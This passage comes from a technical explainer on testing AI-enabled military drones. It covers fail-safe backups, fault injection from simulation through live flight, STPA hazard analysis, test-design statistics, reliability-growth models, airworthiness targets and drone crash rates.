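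The most direct solution is to give the monitor its own sensors, which need to be of a different kind, such as a radar altimeter to check height or a camera to check movement over the ground. The extra sensors add weight, cost and power use, which matter most on a small quadcopter, and they cause more needless takeovers. If each of two sensors gives a false alarm once in 100 flight hours, and the backup takes over whenever either does, the drone will abandon its task about once every 50 hours.

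Designers can also widen the margins, which needs no new hardware but shrinks the area where the AI can fly freely. Suppose the example drone must stay inside a one-kilometre square. With a 50-metre margin on every side, the AI can fly at full speed in any direction over 81 per cent of the square. With an 80-metre margin, that falls to 71 per cent. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its wind estimate is wrong by 5 metres a second, its position error may grow by 300 metres a minute. After one minute the margin would have to be 350 metres, leaving 9 per cent of the square, and after a minute and a half no usable area would remain. A wider margin protects only against errors up to the size the designer allowed for. It would not stop a drone whose position is wrong by 600 metres if the software is still set for an error of 30 metres.

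A third option is a backup that needs fewer sensors than the AI, such as the descent without position control that PX4 and ArduPilot already use. The drone may drift with the wind as it descends and cross the fence that the monitor was enforcing. The monitor still has to detect that the position estimate is unreliable before it can choose this backup.

F3269 allows several backups, so a drone could use a more demanding one while its sensors work and a cruder one when they fail. Each backup needs its own switching condition and its own tests. The crudest, cutting the motors, requires almost no sensor data, but it destroys the drone and is acceptable only where nobody is underneath.

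## Causing failures on purpose in simulation and in flight

A fail-safe response runs only after something has failed, so a drone can make hundreds of normal flights without using it. Testers therefore cause failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection. They usually start in simulation and cause a failure in flight only after the drone has handled it on the ground.

Suppose a fixed-wing drone is flying up a valley at 30 metres a second, 60 metres above the ground, and has to turn back. Banked at 30 degrees, it flies a half-circle with a radius of about 160 metres in 17 seconds, and its planned path stays at least 60 metres from the hillside. Halfway round, it loses satellite navigation. If it levelled its wings and waited for the signal to return, as it safely could high above the ground, it would hit the hillside about seven seconds later. It should instead finish the turn using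 its gyroscopes and compass, climb, and fly out on a stored heading.

### From a hazard to a test case

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps testers find cases like this before a flight. It treats safety as a problem of control, so it covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. It then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. Next, the team works out when each command would be unsafe, and finally why a controller might still give it.

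The third step uses four standard categories. For the command "level the wings", they might produce the following list.

| Category | Unsafe control action in the valley |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The drone keeps turning after it has come round, and circles into the hillside |
| Given when it should not be | The drone levels its wings halfway round and flies straight at the hillside |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The drone levels out two seconds late, 22 degrees off its heading |
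| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The drone flies straight on past the next bend in the valley |

When the team investigates the second row, it might find that the drone works out its height above the ground by looking up its position on a terrain map. Without a position, the lookup fails, and the software defaults to the response for high flight. Each part works as its designers intended, so an analysis of broken parts alone would probably miss the problem.

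The team can now write a test case that removes the satellite signal halfway round the turn. To pass, the drone must stay at least 30 metres from the ground and the hillside, start climbing within two seconds, leave on the right heading and report the fault. If the signal returns, the drone must not descend until the receiver's readings have matched those of the other sensors for ten seconds. In a real programme, these limits would come from the drone's requirements.

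McCafferty and Bumgardner's *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* describes the process for a remotely piloted model of an airliner. Their team analysed 33 control actions and found 73 ways they could be unsafe. In one, the operator fails to switch off the autopilot as the aircraft approaches danger, possibly because a satellite navigation error shows the aircraft in the wrong place on the map. The team's proposed remedies included an automatic warning and a procedure for navigating by compass from the last known position. When a remedy depended on a function working, the team treated checking that function as a possible test point.

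*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports on the XQ-58A, a jet-powered drone that machine-learning agents first flew in July 2023. The team held three sessions totalling 11 days and assumed that the AI "could do anything at any time". According to the Department of Defense, the analysis found 50 more safety-critical issues after the mandatory safety reviews had finished, and led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

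According to McCafferty and Bumgardner, STPA takes much longer than a conventional hazard review and does not show whether engineers built the system correctly. The results also depend heavily on the analysts' expertise and include no probabilities. A team still has to rank the hazards separately, for example with the American military's standard risk matrix.

### The same failure at four stages

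The team takes the test case through four stages. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a similar progression, from simulation through real hardware to supervised flight, for AI agents that flew the X-62A test jet.

| Stage | What the team injects | What it records | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | A missing, frozen or false satellite position | True and estimated position, changes of mode, every command | All the limits in the test case |
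| Hardware-in-the-loop | The same faults, fed to the real flight computer | Also processor load, message delays and commands to the control surfaces | The same limits, with no late or missing commands |
| Surrogate aircraft | The same faults, fed only to the software under test | Also the AI's internal state and the surrogate's own position | The same limits, measured against imaginary terrain |
| Live flight | A simulated fault, then real jamming if the range permits it | Also position from radar or another independent tracker | The same limits, without help from a safety pilot |

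### Software simulation

PX4's *Failure Injection* lists commands for software simulation that switch off a satellite receiver, freeze its reading or make the reading wrong. Newer software can also add a constant error, random noise or a growing drift to gyroscope and accelerometer readings.

A missing signal is much easier to detect than a plausible false position, so a team that only switches off the navigation receiver has tested the easier failure.

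The simulator records the drone's true position, so testers can compare it with the position its software estimated. This matters because a drone whose estimate is 100 metres wrong can still miss a hillside by luck.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends failure path testing, which follows the whole sequence of events that could lead from a fault to an accident. In the valley, the receiver stops, the estimator reports the loss, the planner changes the route and the flight controller starts to climb. Testers can disrupt any of these steps, for example by delaying the estimator's message, filling the computer's memory, or restoring the signal just as the planner changes the route. They then check that the drone reports the fault and recovers or degrades in a controlled way. The guidebook advises automating these tests and repeating them after code changes.

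This kind of testing can also raise false alarms or miss faults that do not appear under the test conditions. According to the guidebook, mapping every failure path can be difficult because there are so many. A complete list is impossible in practice for a drone that has to deal with weather, terrain and an enemy, so a team can only keep adding paths as it discovers them.

Automatic domain randomisation, originally used to train machine-learning models, can also add variety to tests that the team did not plan. Software generates many versions of the same turn, varying the environment, such as wind and terrain, and the aircraft, such as sensor noise and how fast its control surfaces move. Testers can reproduce each version, so if one causes a failure, they can run it again after a repair.

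The method needs a lot of computing power, and people still have to choose realistic ranges. If the simulated wind never exceeds 10 metres a second, even a million runs won't show how the drone handles a gust of 15. The guidebook also warns that unintended bias in the randomisation can skew the results.

### Cutting down 59,049 combinations

Suppose the team chooses ten conditions for the turn: wind, speed, bank angle, height, payload, battery charge, terrain, type of signal fault, length of the fault and the moment it begins. With three levels for each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Simulating them all one after another, at 80 seconds a run, would take about 55 days, and flying them all at 20 test flights a day would take more than eight years. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations.

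The guidebook recommends design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for getting more information from fewer tests. One simple example is a pairwise design, which tests every combination of levels for each pair of conditions. Ten conditions with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations, for a total of 405. Each run covers 45 of these combinations, and about 15 well-chosen runs can cover them all.

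A pairwise design works if two conditions are enough to cause the failure. For example, the drone may lose its signal at the start of the turn just as the wind shifts by 5 metres a second towards the hillside. Without a position fix, it could drift 85 metres before it completes the turn, which is more than the 60-metre gap to the hillside. The design would include this combination if both the early signal loss and the wind change were among the chosen levels.

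If the failure also requires a heavy payload, the design may miss it, because 15 runs can cover at most 1,800 of the 3,240 combinations of three conditions.

| Method | Simulated runs | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 59,049 | Every failure at the chosen levels | Failures between the levels |
| Pairwise design | About 15 | Any failure that two chosen levels are enough to cause | At least 44% of three-way combinations |
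| Random combinations | 120 | A given three-way combination, with 99% probability | A given five-way combination, with 61% probability |
| Adaptive search | Depends on the results | The edge of a dangerous region | A separate region that the search never enters |

Even the full set of 59,049 combinations can miss a failure that depends on exact timing. If the signal is cut only at the start, middle or end of the turn, the tests will miss a fault that appears only when the loss comes between 5.0 and 5.3 seconds. If the moment is chosen at random, it would take about 165 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting that window.

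*Avis* (2021) describes a tool that looks for such windows in PX4 and ArduPilot by injecting sensor failures around changes of operating mode, when the software is more likely to mishandle them. The tool found ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the software's developers had reproduced. For the valley turn, this suggests cutting the signal when the drone enters the turn, when it starts to climb and when it levels out, as well as at regular intervals.

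An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next run. With the wind shifting towards the hillside, the drone might pass if it loses the signal 14 seconds into the turn but fail if it loses it at 6 seconds. Six more runs, each at the midpoint of the interval that still contains the change, narrow the boundary to about an eighth of a second. The guidebook's boundary search applies the same idea to many conditions at once, looking for places where a small change in the input causes a large change in the outcome. Flight tests are expensive, and these are also good places to use them.

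*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) saves time in obstacle-avoidance testing by using a crude, fast simulator to predict which obstacle layouts will bring a drone dangerously close to an obstacle (less than 1.5 metres). Only those layouts go to the detailed simulator, where one test can take several minutes. But if the crude simulator wrongly predicts a safe flight, the detailed simulator may never run that case.

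An unrestricted search can also find the same weakness repeatedly. The competition described in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) therefore scores a set of tests on their diversity as well as on how close the drone comes to an obstacle. A military team could similarly reserve part of its computing time for conditions far from any known failure.

### What 11,160 simulated tests found

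In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone that runs on PX4. They used fuzz testing, which feeds a system large numbers of varied or unexpected inputs. Their tool changed the drone's mode at different moments, triggered fail-safes and geofences, and in some tests added wind, compass interference or satellite navigation noise.

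The researchers ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, averaging about 80 seconds each. Of these, 77 failed, and the tool grouped them into 11 failure cases. After inspecting the logs with the drone's lead software architect, the team concluded that eight were real faults. The other three were false alarms, caused by a mistake in the rules for judging a pass, which used a different name for the hovering mode from the one PX4 reports.

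In one real fault, satellite navigation noise made the drone switch rapidly between landing and taking off. In another, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. The pilot's command failed in every run when it came within the first second, and in 65 per cent of runs when it came between one and five seconds. After five seconds it always worked, so a single test late in the take-off would have missed the fault.

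The drone's developers had found one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that injecting faults at varied times finds problems that ordinary testing misses. But the evidence comes from a single drone system built by the researchers' own group, so another drone might have more or fewer hidden faults, and nobody knows how many remained in this one after the 11,160 tests.

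### Real computers on a bench

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the drone's real flight computer sits on a bench while a simulator supplies its sensor readings and responds to its commands. This lets the team find delays that don't appear when the software runs on a desktop computer. If the recognition model overloads the onboard processor during the turn, for example, the command to climb may arrive a second late.

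According to the Department of Defense, some decision software can run only in real time, so speeding up a simulation may make it less realistic. A 17-second turn takes at least 17 seconds to test on the bench, so the team repeats only the most informative simulated cases there.

The guidebook recommends a test user interface that lets a tester alter sensor readings, inject software faults or override control algorithms while recording what happens. In the valley test, the tester could set the interface to freeze the satellite position as soon as the bank angle reaches 30 degrees, so that the timing is the same in every run. The interface should also have safety features, such as an emergency stop, and secure access controls to keep attackers from using it against the drone.

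A comprehensive interface can be expensive and complex to build, and the guidebook lists limited realism among its drawbacks. Switching off a receiver stops its data all at once, whereas a real jammer may make the receiver lose satellites one at a time, recover for half a second and then report a poor position. Testers can get closer to real jamming by replaying recorded interference, but the recordings cover only the jammers and antennas used to make them.

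Tests also need to cover faults in the computer. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) describes injecting faults into the processor that runs PX4's fail-safe code, both in simulation and on a real microcontroller. If the processor skips the instruction that starts the climb, the drone will not climb, even if its sensor check works perfectly.

### Flying on a surrogate aircraft

The drone's software flies on a surrogate aircraft before it flies on the drone. The guidebook suggests starting with a foam hobby aircraft or a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark and progressing to the X-62A. The surrogate exposes the software to real wind, vibration and delayed control responses, while the surrogate's own well-tested systems keep the aircraft safe.

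For the valley turn, the test interface can hide satellite navigation from the software under test while the surrogate's own autopilot keeps using it. The team can also place an imaginary valley in the terrain map, 1,000 metres above the real ground. If the software steers into the imaginary hillside, it fails the test without crashing the aircraft.

Causing failures on purpose requires safety limits that testers can adjust. Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A team could not easily change the speed and altitude limits at which the aircraft automatically disabled the AI, so testing that mechanism would have meant flying to the real limits. They recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design process.

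The X-62A's safety system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. This kind of runtime assurance protects the aircraft during risky tests, but it can also hide a failure. If the AI flies toward an imaginary hillside and the monitor takes over before the aircraft reaches it, the team should record that the AI failed and the monitor worked.

Cognitive instrumentation records the AI's internal state, which helps the team work out why the AI failed. The log might include the drone's estimate of its position, its map of nearby obstacles, the manoeuvres it considered and the one it chose. Suppose the satellite signal disappears and the estimator reports the loss 0.3 seconds later, but the planner still has a height above ground of 900 metres. The fault is then in the information the planner received, and retraining the AI to turn more sharply would not fix it.

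According to the guidebook, such records help a team distinguish coding errors from unsuitable algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. But instrumentation adds engineering costs and can produce more data than the team can handle. Even a complete record of a neural network's internal values may not explain its decision, so the team may need other tools for interpreting AI.

A surrogate also flies differently from the final drone. The foam aircraft might turn within 40 metres where the drone needs 160, so its results are useful for checking whether the software recognises the lost signal, but much less useful for measuring the distance to the hillside. The guidebook similarly warns about how far surrogate results apply.

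### The live test

The team can now fly the actual drone over a test range, one step at a time. The team might first hide the satellite signal from the drone in straight flight at 1,000 metres, then in a gentle turn, then in the full turn above imaginary terrain. If the drone passes all these tests, the team can reduce the height. Real jamming comes last because it can affect the range's equipment and other users of the signal.

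A pilot aboard a surrogate jet, or a remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft, stands ready to take over. The team sets the takeover limits in advance, such as 50 metres from the hillside when the pass limit is 30. The margin gives the pilot time to react, but a takeover at 50 metres ends the test before the team can learn whether the drone would have recovered. A takeover therefore cannot count as a pass. If the remote pilot's link could also fail, the range needs a separate flight termination system and a way to track the drone without satellites.

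The pilot must also know what is in control. On the XQ-58A, Bowers and Thomas found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the AI agent's status, and that "autonomy mode" did not always mean the agent was flying. The aircraft's command limiters kept each command within its minimum and maximum, but could not prevent unsafe combinations of commands or oscillations that grew with each correction. The team could reduce such risks by changing the test procedures, but fixing the design earlier would have been better.

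### How well simulated failures match real ones

Chambers and colleagues tested six of their eight real faults on a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors. Four appeared again, and one of these nearly caused a crash before the pilot intervened. The other two, both involving geofences, did not appear; the real drone obeyed commands that the simulated one had ignored or delayed. They could not test the satellite navigation fault in flight because they had no easy way to control signal conditions outdoors, and they skipped the eighth fault because it could have caused a crash.

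Four out of six is encouraging, but the flights tested only failures already found in simulation, so they could not show how many real failures the simulation missed. The team did find one difference from the simulation by chance, when the geofence behaved inconsistently in the field and often triggered earlier than expected.

A simulation may be least accurate in the details that matter most after a sensor fails. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) tested a drone's guidance without satellite navigation, but only in software. The simulated sensors did not fully reproduce vibration, temperature or electromagnetic interference, artificial gyroscope drift was turned off, and the weather model did not fully represent gusts. A drone that has lost its satellite signal in a valley depends on its gyroscopes and its estimate of the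 wind, so passing such a simulation would be weak evidence that it would survive a turn in a real valley.

Simulated results can match real ones in normal flight. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports nine manoeuvres, including landing and collision avoidance, each flown 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality, with statistically equivalent overall success rates. But *Computing on the Fly* (2026) warns that AI trained only in simulation often fails catastrophically on physical drones, because of effects such as turbulence, slow motors and reflected satellite signals. Both findings can hold if the *FlightDiffusion* drone flew in conditions that its simulator modelled well. Neither paper shows how closely simulated sensor failures match real ones.

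More data on real faults would help. *RflyMAD* (2023) is a public collection of 5,629 multicopter flights with 11 types of fault. Software- and hardware-in-the-loop simulations supply 2,566 flights each, and the other 497, or about 9 per cent, are real. Testers should keep simulated and real results separate. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) uses only simulated flights for its statistics and reports each real flight individually.

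The Department of Defense recommends that teams comparing simulated and real flights check the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the drone's average distance from the hillside is 45 metres in both, but the standard deviation is 2 metres in simulation and 10 in flight. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about one real flight in 15 would come closer than the 30-metre limit, but almost no simulated flights would.

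The team can then use the real flights to improve the simulation. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that recreates real drone flights in simulation and generates harder versions of them. For the valley turn, testers could adjust the wind and sensor models until the simulation reproduces the recorded flight, including its errors. They could then make the signal loss happen a second earlier or strengthen the wind, and fly the new cases in which the drone comes closest to the hillside.

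## How much testing it takes to show that a drone is reliable

Causing failures on purpose shows how a drone responds to them. A buyer also needs to know how often failures will happen in ordinary use, and measuring that can take far more flying than a test programme has the time or money to do.

### What counts as a failure

A drone's reliability is the probability that it does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Its failure rate is the number of failures divided by the hours flown, and the mean time between failures is the inverse of that rate. Ten failures in 2,000 flight hours give a failure rate of 0.005 per hour and a mean time between failures of 200 hours. If the rate stays constant, the reliability over t hours is

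R(t) = exp(−t/m)

where m is the mean time between failures. In this example, a two-hour flight has a reliability of 99 per cent, but the chance of flying 200 hours without a failure is only 37 per cent.

These figures depend on what the team counts as a failure. Suppose a drone fails to complete its task on 100 of 1,000 flights. Ten of those 100 flights also end in the loss of the aircraft, and one of the ten losses endangers somebody. The drone has a mission reliability of 90 per cent, a loss rate of 1 per cent and a dangerous failure rate of 0.1 per cent. A fail-safe response can improve one figure and worsen another. For example, a drone that flies home whenever it detects a possible error in its satellite position will abandon more missions but may crash less often.

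### The zero-failure rule

The simplest reliability test is a series of flights without a single failure. If each flight succeeds independently with probability R, the chance that n flights in a row succeed is Rⁿ. A mediocre drone can therefore pass a short test by luck. To guard against this, the team makes n large enough that a drone with a reliability of only R would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

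n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives 229.1, so the drone needs 230 flawless flights.

| Reliability to show | Flawless flights at 90% confidence | Flawless flights at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

American test ranges want flight termination systems to reach 99.9 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take at least 2,995 complete trials, which few teams could run, so the ranges accept design analysis and component tests as part of the evidence.

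The confidence level describes the test method. If many teams each made 230 test flights with a drone that was exactly 99 per cent reliable, about one in ten teams would see no failures. Passing the test does not mean that the drone has a 90 per cent chance of being at least 99 per cent reliable.

The rule can also reject good drones. A drone with 99.9 per cent reliability has a 21 per cent chance of failing at least once in 230 flights. If the team allows one failure, it needs 388 flights to support the same claim, but the same drone then has a 94 per cent chance of passing. The team must choose between the two rules before the first flight. If it starts with 230 flights and extends the test only after seeing a failure, a bad drone has two chances to pass, and the true confidence falls below 90 per cent.

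### How many hours a rare loss requires

For losses per flight hour, the equivalent formula is

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

where T is the number of hours without a loss and λ is the highest loss rate the team is willing to accept. To show at most one loss per 100,000 hours at 90 per cent confidence, the drones must fly about 230,000 hours without a loss. One aircraft would need 26 years of continuous flight. Fifty aircraft that each flew 20 hours a week would need more than four years.

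Test programmes are much shorter. One flight-test series for the F-16's automatic ground-collision system lasted 141 hours. If a new drone flew for 141 hours without crashing, that would show only, with 90 per cent confidence, that it crashes less than once every 61 hours on average.

A large fleet in service can collect the hours quickly. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) reports ten destroyed aircraft in the fiscal year, or 0.58 per 100,000 flight hours. That implies about 1.7 million hours, so the Air Force flies 230,000 hours in roughly seven weeks. A new type of drone has no such record when officials decide whether to buy it.

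### Reliability growth

During development, a drone changes as engineers repair the faults they find. The American National Academies call the Pentagon's traditional process "test, analyze, and fix". If this works, failures become less frequent, and a simple average over the whole test underestimates the latest version's reliability.

The Crow-AMSAA model describes this improvement. Larry Crow developed it at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, according to ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*. The expected number of failures after t hours of testing is

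N(t) = k × tᵇ

where k sets the scale and b measures the trend. If b is 1, the failure rate is constant. If b is below 1, the drone is improving, and its current mean time between failures is the average so far divided by b. The table uses k = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Test hours | Failures so far | Average time between failures | Current time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 hours | 20 hours |
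| 400 | 20 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 900 | 30 | 30 hours | 60 hours |
| 1,600 | 40 | 40 hours | 80 hours |

In this example, each doubling of the time between failures takes four times as many test hours. Reaching 160 hours between failures would mean testing for 6,400 hours and investigating 80 failures.

The team estimates b from the times at which failures occurred:

b = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

Here n is the number of failures, T is the length of the test and tᵢ is the time of each failure. If a 100-hour test has failures at 5, 20, 45 and 80 hours, b is about 0.71. The average time between failures is 25 hours over the whole test, and the estimate for the end of the test is 35 hours. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four failures. A fifth failure at 99 hours would reduce it to about 22 hours.

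Engineers sometimes wait until a test is over to make repairs. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* therefore distinguishes demonstrated reliability, which comes from test data on the existing version, from projected reliability, which estimates the effect of the repairs. Suppose a drone fails ten times in 500 hours, six times because of the same loose connector. Its demonstrated reliability is 50 hours between failures. If engineers expect a new connector to prevent 80 per cent of those six failures, a simple projection is about 96 hours. But nobody has flown the new connector yet, and the projection leaves out any new faults the connector may introduce.

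Such models help a programme plan its tests, estimate current reliability and check whether it is on course to meet its requirement, but they do not ensure that it will. Half of the 52 major American defence systems that the Pentagon's test office reported on between 2006 and 2011 fell short on reliability, according to Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015) in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"*. They say the perceived urgency of deploying new technology often leads the Pentagon to field systems that have not demonstrated adequate reliability.

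### Why an update can invalidate earlier flights

A growth curve works best when each repair changes only one small part, as replacing a connector does. But retraining a recognition model can change its response to every image, including images it used to classify correctly.

CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (2013) says a team should not use a growth-tracking model to assess the latest version if repairs have changed reliability too unevenly for the model to fit the data. The Pentagon's test guidebook also warns that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. A drone that seems to improve from January to June may simply be flying in better weather.

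Frequent updates leave little time to test any one version. If a team flies 50 hours a week and installs new software every Monday, a week without failures shows only that the current version fails less than once every 22 hours on average, at 90 per cent confidence. To use older flights as evidence, the team has to argue that the update could not have affected what those flights tested.

Good software design makes it easier to argue that earlier test results still apply after a software change. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest so that a change to non-critical code needs less testing. Hours flown with the same motors and airframe still count as evidence about those parts, as long as the new software doesn't put more strain on them. If a model keeps learning in service, even last week's results describe only the version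 that was tested.

### Two sensors that fail together

A designer can often meet a demanding reliability target in calculations by adding a spare. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both will fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance of losing both becomes

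P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that one sensor fails and β is the shared fraction. The first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, and the second is less than one in a million. The shared cause makes a double failure about 100 times as likely.

| Sensors | Shared share of failures | Chance that all fail in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
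| Two | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |

When some sensor failures share a cause, adding a third identical sensor barely improves reliability. Cutting the fraction of failures that share a cause from 10 to 1 per cent improves it much more.

Jamming and icing can make duplicate parts fail together. Three satellite receivers on one drone all lose the same signal when it is jammed, and the two airspeed probes on Watchkeeper WK042 very probably became blocked in the same rain. The receivers may almost never fail together on a training range without jamming, then do so on nearly every flight near a jammer, so an average over all flights doesn't show how often to expect these failures in either place.

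The first edition of STANAG 4671, NATO's rules for heavier fixed-wing drones, addresses several common-cause failures. It requires heating or equivalent ice protection for airspeed probes. If the aircraft needs two probes, they must be far enough apart that one bird cannot damage both. Redundant systems should have redundant power sources where possible, and the safety analysis has to consider multiple failures and undetected faults.

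### The numbers in airworthiness standards

For light fixed-wing drones, NATO limits the combined probability of all catastrophic failures per flight hour. In the 2014 edition of its standard, the limit is 1 in 10,000 for drones below 15 kilograms. For heavier drones, up to 150 kilograms, the limit is 0.0015 divided by the weight in kilograms.

A failure is catastrophic if it would probably cause uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash, or may kill a member of the crew or ground staff. A controlled descent that destroys the drone but is unlikely to kill anyone is only "hazardous", and NATO accepts each failure of that kind at ten times the probability of a catastrophic one. A fail-safe response should turn an uncontrolled crash into a controlled one, which therefore helps a designer meet the target.

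From 2011 until recently, the British target was at most one aircraft loss from a technical fault per million flying hours, counting all faults together, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA/RI/2024/06* (2024). The Authority's current *Design Safety Targets* instead gives benchmarks for individual failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls.

| Rule | Drone | Highest accepted frequency | What it covers |
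|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, light class | Under 15 kg | 1 in 10,000 hours | All catastrophic failures together |
| NATO, light class | 50 kg | 1 in 33,000 hours | All catastrophic failures together |
| NATO, light class | 150 kg | 1 in 100,000 hours | All catastrophic failures together |
| Britain, certified | Up to 5,670 kg | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours | Each condition that can cause death or aircraft loss |
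| Britain, certified | Over 5,670 kg | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours | Each condition that can cause death or aircraft loss |
| Britain, "S2" category | Depends on the agreed assurance level | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million hours | Uncontrolled loss of the aircraft |

The British method comes from airliner regulation. Past accidents suggested a rate of about one crash from technical causes per 10 million flying hours. Regulators assumed that a large airliner had about 100 failure conditions that could cause such a crash, so they allowed each condition one-hundredth of that rate, or one crash per billion hours. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that a simple drone may have far fewer than 100 such conditions.

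When EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, consulted on targets for high-risk light drones in 2024, several commenters questioned its thresholds, including one of 1 in 100 million, and some called them arbitrary. Test flights could never verify the 1 in 100 million threshold before a drone entered service, because the zero-failure formula would require 230 million hours without a failure.

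Engineers divide the failure probability that these targets permit among the aircraft's systems, then use component test data and service records to calculate whether each system stays within its share. This works for parts with known failure rates, such as valves. According to the Military Aviation Authority, software can't be given a predicted failure probability, so its developers have to follow a rigorous process instead. A drone may therefore meet its numerical target even though the calculation excludes its AI.

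### How often military drones crash

Official American statistics focus on Class A mishaps, which are accidents that destroy a military aircraft, cost at least $2.5 million, or cause death or permanent total disability. This definition and the Reaper figures below come from *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). Years are American fiscal years, which end in September.

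| US Air Force aircraft | Period | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uncrewed | 2016 | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | 3.58 | Air Force Times |
| All uncrewed | 2023 | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | 2.91 | Air Force Times |
| All crewed | 2023 | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | 1.18 | Air Force Times |
| Reaper | 2015–2021 | Class A mishaps per year | 7.2 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
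| Reaper | 2015–2021 | Aircraft destroyed per year | Nearly 4.6 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

In 2023, uncrewed aircraft had about two and a half times the accident rate of crewed ones. These rates count Class A mishaps, which include accidents that lead to expensive repairs as well as those that destroy the aircraft. About 64 Reapers have been destroyed for every 100 Class A mishaps involving the aircraft.

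Turning the annual Reaper losses into a rate requires the fleet's flight hours. If the fleet flew 200,000 to 300,000 hours a year, an assumption made here only to show the scale, the loss rate would be between 1.5 and 2.3 per 100,000 hours, at least 15 times the old British limit. This comparison makes the Reaper look worse than it should, because the British limit covered only technical faults and American mishaps also include human error. But the mishap figures leave out aircraft that an enemy shot down, which lowers the rate.

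Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If the true average is 4.6 losses a year, about one year in four will have at most two losses or at least eight, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed. The Air Force stopped updating its public Reaper mishap data after 2021, so any more recent trend is hard to judge.

### AI errors come in clusters

The zero-failure rule assumes that test flights are independent and resemble the drone's flights in service. Both assumptions often fail for AI-enabled drones, because AI errors tend to cluster in conditions that were rare in the training data.

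Suppose a recognition model chooses landing sites, and its success rate depends on the weather.

| Weather | Success rate | Share of test flights | Share of winter missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.8% | 90% | 20% |
| Fog | 97% | 8% | 20% |
| Snow | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Overall success | | 99% | 81% |

The model is the same in the last two columns. The team measured its average reliability correctly, but that average applies only to the mix of weather in the test.

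Repeated trials can also contain less information than their number suggests. If 230 landings consist of ten at each of 23 sites, the ten results from one site will probably be similar. A standard correction for this is

effective trials = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

where g is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 230 landings are worth about 42 independent ones and support a reliability claim of about 95 per cent instead of 99. In a fully deterministic simulation, running the same case 230 times provides the evidence of one run.

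### Testing by condition and using earlier evidence

One remedy is to stratify the test, which means dividing it by condition and reporting the results for each separately. To show 99 per cent reliability in clear weather, fog and snow, the team needs 230 flawless flights in each, or 690 in total. The snow flights would expose the model's weakness in those conditions, probably within the first few flights. The team could then fix the model or forbid it to choose landing sites in snow.

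Stratified testing soon requires an impractical number of flights. Flying 230 times in each of the 59,049 combinations for the valley turn would take more than 13 million flights. The team also has to know which conditions matter. If the model fails on wet concrete at sunset and the team hasn't made that combination a category, the failures will again be hidden in an average.

Bayesian statistics can reduce the number of flights needed by using what the team already knows. The team starts with a probability distribution for the drone's reliability and updates it after each result. If the team starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, it needs 229 flawless flights to be 90 per cent sure that the drone is at least 99 per cent reliable. Unlike a confidence level, this 90 per cent is the probability that the drone is that reliable, but it depends on the starting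 assumption.

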